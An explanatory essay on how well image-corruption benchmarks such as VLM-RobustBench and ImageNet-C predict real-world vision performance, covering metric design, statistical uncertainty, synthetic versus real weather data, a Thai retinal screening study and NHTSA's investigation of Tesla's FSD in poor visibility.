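*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested whether vision-language models do worse on more heavily damaged images. It used 42 operations at low, mid and high levels and seven with no levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly depend on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are closer to university exam questions.

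Low-severity glass blur reduced accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 points, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness reduced it by only 1.6. A separate table lists a 4.0-point drop for darkening in the Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.6 average but is still smaller than their 7.0-point drop for glass blur. The largest drop was 33.9 points, from an enlarging operation called "upsample" at its high level. Strong elastic transformation reduced accuracy by 23 to 29 points, but strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by only 0.3.

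Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models perform well when colour and brightness change but badly when the position of fine detail changes. They suggest this may be because vision transformers cut an image into patches, and moving or stretching detail changes what each patch contains. The large losses are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

The glass blur result may have a simpler explanation. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and blurs the image, but the benchmark's settings list only the blur strength as changing between levels. In the InternVL models, accuracy losses shrink from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 points as the blurring gets stronger. If the amount of swapping stays the same, stronger blurring may smooth over the displaced pixels, so "low" may not be the mildest setting.

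Some operations may also change the correct answer. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns a white cat black. Mirroring lowers MMBench scores by 6.9 points and inversion by 10.1, but part of each drop could come from models correctly describing the altered picture. Among the question categories, image style has the largest average drop, and some of the operations arguably change an image's style.

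### How much does the model need the picture?

A model can answer some questions without looking at the image, for example by ruling out implausible options. Damage to the image can't cost it those answers, so a small loss may only mean that the picture was of little use. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with the images removed. They define visual gain as the accuracy that the picture adds, and divide each loss by it:

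$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}.$$

At a relative corruption error (RCE) of 100%, a model does only as well with the damaged picture as with no picture, and above 100% it does worse. Visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

| Operation | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro | RCE on MMBench | RCE on MMMU-Pro |
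|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsample, high | 30.7 points | 8.7 points | 66% | 73% |
| Elastic transformation, high | 25.3 points | 8.6 points | 54% | 73% |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 points | 5.5 points | 17% | 45% |

The damage on MMMU-Pro looks much smaller in percentage points, but for all three operations it is larger as a share of what the picture adds to the score.

### What can 869 questions show?

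The large losses are too big and too consistent to be chance. Low glass blur costs each of the nine models between 5.6 and 10.7 points on MMBench. Smaller differences are much less certain. If a share $a$ of answers changes from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, the 95% margin of error on the loss is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b}{n}}$$

for $n$ questions. At the low level, $a$ and $b$ average 1.8% and 1.1% on MMBench, which gives a margin of about 1.1 points for one model. On MMMU-Pro it is about 1.7 points. Many of the low-level losses are smaller than that.

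This matters for the finding that accuracy often fails to fall steadily as damage increases. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model lost more at one level than at the next one up, and found violations in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Even an operation with no effect would usually produce a violation, because only one of the six possible orders of three different losses rises steadily. They argue that their fixed random seeds rule out sampling variation, but the seeds only make a repeat run give the same result. A different set of 869 questions could still give a different one.

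Normalising by visual gain adds uncertainty when the gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain on MMMU-Pro is only 7.1 points, and the margin of error on that difference could be around five points. Its average RCE is −6.8%, which Saxena and colleagues read as corruption improving its performance. That is an accuracy improvement of about half a point, or fewer than three questions out of 532. A few chance errors on the clean images would be enough to produce it.

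### Weighting corruptions by how often they occur

The mCE does not account for how often each corruption occurs, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness does. It also counts all five severity levels equally, even though light fog may be far more common than dense fog in a given place.

Suppose that model A misclassifies 20% of foggy images and 60% of noisy ones, while model B misclassifies 35% and 40%.

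| Share of foggy images | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 24.0% | 35.5% |

B is better if fog and noise are equally common. If 90% of the images are foggy, A makes about a third fewer mistakes than B. The two models tie when about 57% of the images are foggy, so someone choosing between them only needs to know whether the real share of foggy images is above or below that.

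A model with a lower error than another on every corruption at every level will rank higher under any weighting. The weights matter most when models have different strengths. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is an average of Corruption Errors that range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Its raw error rates are about 32% on brightened images and 74% on images with glass blur. The average is a poor guide for anyone whose images regularly have only one of these corruptions.

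Because each corruption type counts equally, the weight of a family such as blur also depends on how many types the designers divided it into. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so noise makes up 20% of the score and blur 27%. Splitting motion blur into horizontal and vertical versions would give blur more weight, even though blur would be no more common in real images.

### Worst cases, classes and confidence

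Saxena and colleagues' VLM-RobustBench reports two measures of serious failure alongside averages. Worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy in any of the 133 settings. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The paper also reports an mCE, with Gemma-3-12B replacing AlexNet as the baseline on MMBench.

| Model, on MMBench | mCE | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate |
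|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.9 | 29.4 points | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.8 | 30.2 points | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5 | 26.3 points | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.2 | 33.9 points | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 98.3 | 30.5 points | 9.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has a better mCE than Qwen3-VL-4B but does worse on both measures of serious failure. In their worst settings, the 8B model answers 60.0% of the questions correctly and the 4B model answers 62.1%. Molmo2-8B has the largest single loss of the five models, but InternVL3.5-4B fails severely in about twice as many settings. A user who can keep "upsample" out of the processing software might prefer Molmo2-8B, while a user who can't predict the damage has reason to look at the severe-failure rate.

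Chance affects these measures more than it affects an average. The difference between 5.3% and 3.8% is two settings out of 133. The largest of many uncertain losses also tends to be overestimated, because bad luck partly determines which one is largest. On MMMU-Pro, a loss of only 3.3 points is enough to count as a severe failure for Gemma-3-12B, and that is not far above the margin of error.

An average over images can also hide a failure on particular classes. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 classes. Suppose blur removes so much fine detail that a model gets every breed wrong but misclassifies only 10% of everything else. Its average error is

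$$0.12\times100\%+0.88\times10\%=20.8\%,$$

the same as for a model that makes 20.8% errors in every class. Reporting the error for each class would separate the two. For a single corruption and level, though, ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class, so a measured error of 50% could be off by about 14 points. Combining all 75 versions gives a steadier figure, but it still comes from the same 50 photographs.

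Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's confidence is justified. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses the standard measure, expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

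Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $M$ is the number of groups. Suppose two models each classify 60% of foggy images correctly, one with 60% confidence on every image and the other with 95%. The first has a calibration error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.35. If a system asks a person to check any answer with less than 80% confidence, the person will check all of the first model's answers on foggy images and none of the second's.

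Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves, as it did in Rusak and colleagues' tests of self-learning on ImageNet-C. Erol took 100 images that two vision-language models had both handled correctly and blurred them at roughly ImageNet-C's severity level 2. Each model lost 3 points of accuracy, but these equal losses can't show whether either model became less confident on the images it got wrong.

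### The case for one equally weighted number

A fixed score makes results comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard dataset partly to stop researchers from changing the evaluation criteria or reporting only their best results. If every team could choose its own weights, model A's developers could publish the score that puts 90% of the weight on fog, model B's developers could publish the equally weighted score, and each could claim to have the better model.

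Equal weights also don't require knowing where a model will run. The developers of a general-purpose classifier can't know how often its users will encounter fog, and frequencies from one city's cameras would be wrong for another city. Equal weighting is reasonable when these frequencies are unknown, and an average over all the results is less sensitive to chance than a worst-case score.

These are good reasons to use an mCE for comparing research methods. They are weaker for someone choosing a model for a known camera, because equal weights don't reflect what that person knows about the camera. That user can calculate a more suitable average from the 75 error rates behind an mCE, if the researchers publish them. To calculate per-class errors and calibration, the user would also need the model's individual predictions and confidences, which researchers would have to save and release.

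## How well do benchmark scores predict performance in real conditions?

Benchmark scores can help you choose between models for bad weather or darkness, but they don't predict how often the chosen model will be right. One study of street scenes compared models on synthetic corruptions and on photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models' average scores on the two kinds of images had a correlation of 0.76, but the correlation for fog alone was only 0.35. A complete system's performance is even harder to predict, because it also depends on the camera, the people who use the system and whether the system detects when its view is impaired.

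### From the scene to the prediction

Light from a scene passes through air and a lens to a sensor. The camera's software turns the sensor's readings into a picture, compresses it and sends it to the model. Becker and colleagues, who measured the damage at each ImageNet-C severity level, divide this route into four stages. The last column of the table lists the ImageNet-C corruptions closest to the faults at each stage.

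| Stage | What can go wrong | Closest in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | fog, falling snow, glare, darkness | fog, snow, brightness, contrast |
| Lens and sensor | poor focus, movement during the exposure, ice on the lens, sensor noise | defocus blur, motion blur, frost, Gaussian and shot noise |
| In-camera processing and compression | wrong colours, too much smoothing, heavy compression | JPEG compression, pixelation |
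| Transmission and electronics | lost or scrambled data | impulse noise |

ImageNet-C adds damage to finished photographs. In a real camera, damage occurs before processing is finished, and the later steps change it. Most sensors, for example, record only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. A random error in one pixel therefore spreads to those around it before the software smooths and compresses the picture. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise changes every colour value independently, and only light compression follows. Such differences can greatly affect accuracy. Even light compression made the noise-trained Inception network described earlier far less accurate on noisy images.

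The order of the faults also matters. Suppose a sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is ImageNet-C's level 3. If the camera's software then blurs the picture by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, the noise falls to $0.18/\sqrt{9}=0.06$. If the blur instead comes from a badly focused lens, it happens before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays at 0.18, three times as high.

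Becker and colleagues argue that a detector that copes with Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from another cause, even though the results can look alike. Blur from poor focus depends on the aperture and the distance to the object, motion blur depends on movement and shutter speed, and smoothing by the camera's software is often the same across the whole picture.

Image faults also occur together. In dim light, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which increases motion blur, or amplify the signal, which makes noise more visible. ImageNet-C applies only one corruption at a time. Its 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, or 2,625 combinations across all severity levels, and twice as many if the order matters. The Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark combines two at once, but Becker and colleagues' main experiments use single faults. They point out that researchers can record the order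 of faults they apply themselves, but their framework isn't meant to recover that order from a finished image.

A test of separate photographs also doesn't measure whether errors persist over time. Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 10% of video frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. If they all come from mud on the lens, which hides the car throughout one drive in ten, the chance is one in ten. The average error rate per frame is the same in both cases.

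Bad weather changes the objects in a scene as well as how clearly they appear. Snow covers lane markings, wet roads reflect headlights, and pedestrians put up umbrellas. ImageNet-C's snow corruption adds flakes to a photograph but leaves a summer road bare and dry.

A person who sees a blurred picture can take another one or decide not to use it. ImageNet-C scores the model's answer for every image, with no option to retake or discard a bad one.

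### Synthetic and real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real corruptions directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They set the synthetic corruptions to severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

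The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the area that either of them covers, then averages over the classes. If a car fills 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%.

The last column of the table converts each correlation $r$ into the expected share of model pairs that rank in the same order on both tests, where chance alone would give 50%. The formula, $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, assumes that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution.

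| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each model's lowest score across the 15 corruptions. This score tracked performance on the real images slightly better than the average did.

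The fog result shows that a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real conditions it represents. Unlike real fog, ImageNet-C's fog does not get thicker with distance. Frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog much better. The comparison between brightness and night is less informative because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. A corruption that darkened them might have predicted performance at night better.

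Even setting aside the result for fog, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding from the average correlation of 0.759 that there is no need to photograph real conditions. They correlate raw scores without adjusting for each model's performance on clear images, so part of the correlation probably reflects general performance rather than resistance to bad weather.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the scores are similar. Suppose three models score 60%, 65% and 70% on synthetic damage and 30%, 35% and 40% in real weather. The correlation is 1, but anyone who relied on the synthetic scores would overestimate every model by 30 points.

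*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this analysis in almost the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. It presents the strong correlation for snow, and even the weak ones for brightness and fog, as further support for using synthetic corruptions.

### Real photographs under controlled conditions

Photographs taken outdoors differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the camera. Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to study light and camera settings separately. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced the set, reports that it has 202,000 photographs made from 2,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures.

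*Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adapting camera sensors for vision-language models, describes the test set. Baek and colleagues showed each picture on a monitor and photographed the monitor with the lights on and with the lights off. Under each lighting condition, they took five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for each combination of three shutter speeds, three apertures and three ISO values. ISO controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. This gave 64 photographs of each picture, so the 64,000 test images come from 1,000 pictures.

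The settings cover an enormous range. The brightness of a photograph is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{shutter time}\times\text{ISO}}{(\text{f-number})^2},$$

where a higher f-number means a narrower lens opening. Going from 1/1000 of a second, ISO 250 and f/16 to a quarter of a second, ISO 16,000 and f/5 multiplies this by $250\times64\times10.24$, or about 164,000. A photographer would choose most settings near these extremes only by mistake, and many of the results must be almost black or almost white. An average over all 27 settings is therefore a stress test. The photographs with automatic exposure are closer to ordinary use.

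A monitor also produces its own light, unlike most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Both sets use real lenses and sensors, but the subject is still a flat, motionless copy of an existing photograph, so neither can show how a camera performs with moving objects or with fog that gets thicker with distance.

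Baek and colleagues found that the usual digital augmentations don't cover the shifts in ImageNet-ES. Training on images with these shifts, together with the usual augmentations, made models more robust even on conventional benchmarks. They also found that choosing better camera settings could raise accuracy significantly. The 2025 paper develops this idea into a method called Lens, which adjusts ISO, shutter speed and aperture to suit each scene. A user may therefore be able to fix a poor result by changing the camera settings instead of the model. ImageNet-C can't test this, because its corruptions are added by software to existing photographs.

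For object detectors, Becker and colleagues based their 16 camera and system faults on earlier work on detection under real-world corruptions. These faults have a wider range of causes than ImageNet-C's corruptions, but they are still simulated on COCO photographs. Their severity measurements also require a clean copy of each damaged image, which usually doesn't exist for a photograph from a faulty camera.

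### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes look for it in photographs of the retina, and algorithms had detected it with specialist-level accuracy before clinics began to use them. One validation used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable (clear enough to assess).

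Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study how a deep learning system worked in practice (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They found several social and environmental factors that affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

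The system was added to an existing routine in which a nurse assessed each photograph and an ophthalmologist then reviewed it. Beede and colleagues report that some nurses were better than others at judging the photographs. How much an algorithm helps therefore depends partly on the skill of the person who would otherwise assess the photographs, which no image benchmark measures.

A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which shrinks in bright light, so a clinic room that isn't dark enough can spoil the photograph. If an image is too poor to grade, the nurse has to try again or find another way to get the patient assessed. Suppose a system can grade an image for only 80% of patients, and gets 95% of those images right. A test on gradable images alone would report 95%, but only 76% of patients would get a correct result from the system. Making the system stricter about image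 quality might raise the 95% while leaving more patients without a result.

The Thai study is good evidence that accuracy on selected images isn't enough to tell whether a system will work well in a clinic. To find out how well benchmark scores predict performance, researchers would have to run several models in the same clinics and compare their error rates with their benchmark scores. The study instead used interviews and observation, which can reveal why something goes wrong but don't measure how often. It therefore leaves open whether using a model with a lower mCE would have helped more than darkening the room.

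### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a driver assistance system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. The system senses the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' performance. NHTSA is examining whether this software detects such conditions and warns the driver in time.

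NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. It closed that stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

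Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

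On the same day in March, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and will also look at six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the vehicles are defective. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, a panel would consider whether to force a recall if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue one.

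NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect". Among other things, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone. It also asks for tests of "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the problem with glare.

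Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA agreed on 6 August to extend the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The questions about mileage and about performance in fog, smoke and glare kept the original date. The investigation was still open at that point.

The FSD case provides little evidence about whether robustness benchmarks predict crashes. NHTSA's documents give no benchmark scores for FSD, and nine crashes don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven in similar conditions. For example, a system could have nine crashes in a million miles of poor visibility and 90 in 100 million miles of good visibility. Only one crash in eleven would have happened in poor visibility, but the crash rate per mile would be ten times as high there. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla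 for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but these figures would not show how many of the miles were in fog or glare.

The crashes do illustrate a kind of failure that accuracy scores don't measure. A driver can take over from a system that can no longer detect the road, but only with a warning and enough time to react. Two systems with the same mCE could differ greatly in how often they warn the driver in time.

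### Designing a test for one particular use

A road authority might want a fixed camera to detect stopped vehicles around a bend and warn approaching drivers. An ImageNet-C score might help it choose a starting model, but the authority would need its own test before relying on the system. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for much of the same information. The letter doesn't set a standard for other companies, although it takes some of its definitions from SAE J3016, an industry standard on driving automation.

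**A stated operating range.** The authority should first write down the conditions in which the system must work, in units it can measure, such as visibility of at least 100 metres. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the "operating envelope" of FSD in a similar form. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with known parameters such as visibility range or fog density.

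Detection distance is often a more useful measure than accuracy. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) takes five seconds to reach a vehicle that its system detects 150 metres ahead. If fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres, it takes less than two seconds. The system might label the vehicle correctly in both cases, but only the first leaves the driver much time to brake.

The test also needs images from outside the operating range, where the system should report that the camera can't see. NHTSA asks which conditions FSD recognises and continues through, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise a problem and to alert the driver.

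The authority would do better to collect images of rare conditions separately and weight them by their real frequency than to draw all its images at random from a year of recordings. If dense fog occurs 1% of the time, 1,000 random images will include only about ten with dense fog, and an error rate of 50% measured on ten images could be off by about 30 percentage points. Collecting 400 foggy images separately reduces the margin to about five points, and the authority can then give them a weight of 1% in the overall average.

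These margins assume that the images are independent. Hundreds of frames from one foggy morning show the same fog and light, and perhaps the same parked van, so they provide much less information than images from different mornings. Independence matters most for rare, serious failures. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the system misses fewer than one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the authority would need about 3,000 independent cases without a miss.

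It could take years to record 3,000 vehicles that stop in fog, so the authority will probably need some synthetic images. It should first test these against real ones. Because a fixed camera photographs the same bend in clear air and in fog, the authority could add synthetic fog to the clear pictures until the visibility matches that of a real foggy day, then compare the system's error rates on the synthetic and real foggy images.

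If the system misses 12% of vehicles in synthetic fog and 30% in real fog, the simulation is missing something, perhaps the wet road or the glow of headlights. It might still rank models correctly, which the authority could check by running several models on both sets. But the authority shouldn't use the 12% to estimate how the system will perform.

The check should use the camera the authority plans to install, with its usual software and compression. It should also combine conditions that occur together on the road, such as darkness, rain and a dirty lens.

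The authority needs to know whether the model has trained on pictures from this camera, this bend or this kind of weather. Training on local fog is sensible as long as the test images come from different days. If frames from the same morning are in both sets, the model may do well because it recognises the scene. If the authority plans to install the system at other bends, it should also test on cameras that supplied no training images, as WILDS does with wildlife cameras.

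After release, lenses get dirty, trees grow across the view and software changes. The authority should record every alert, every image the system rejects and the software version in use, and have someone regularly label a random sample of images. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can reveal a problem sooner, but they can miss one completely. The labelled sample will show mistakes that nobody has reported, including missed vehicles that didn't lead to an accident.

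Tesla's difficulty in identifying crashes with FSD engaged shows why a developer should plan these records before release. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash, any comparisons it has made between versions in poor visibility, and a definition of "regressions", a term that Tesla's internal documents often use as a measure of performance. For the road camera, the authority could keep a fixed set of difficult recordings and run every new version on them before installing it. It should also add new recordings over time, because developers who keep adjusting the software to pass the same test may improve the score without improving performance on the road.
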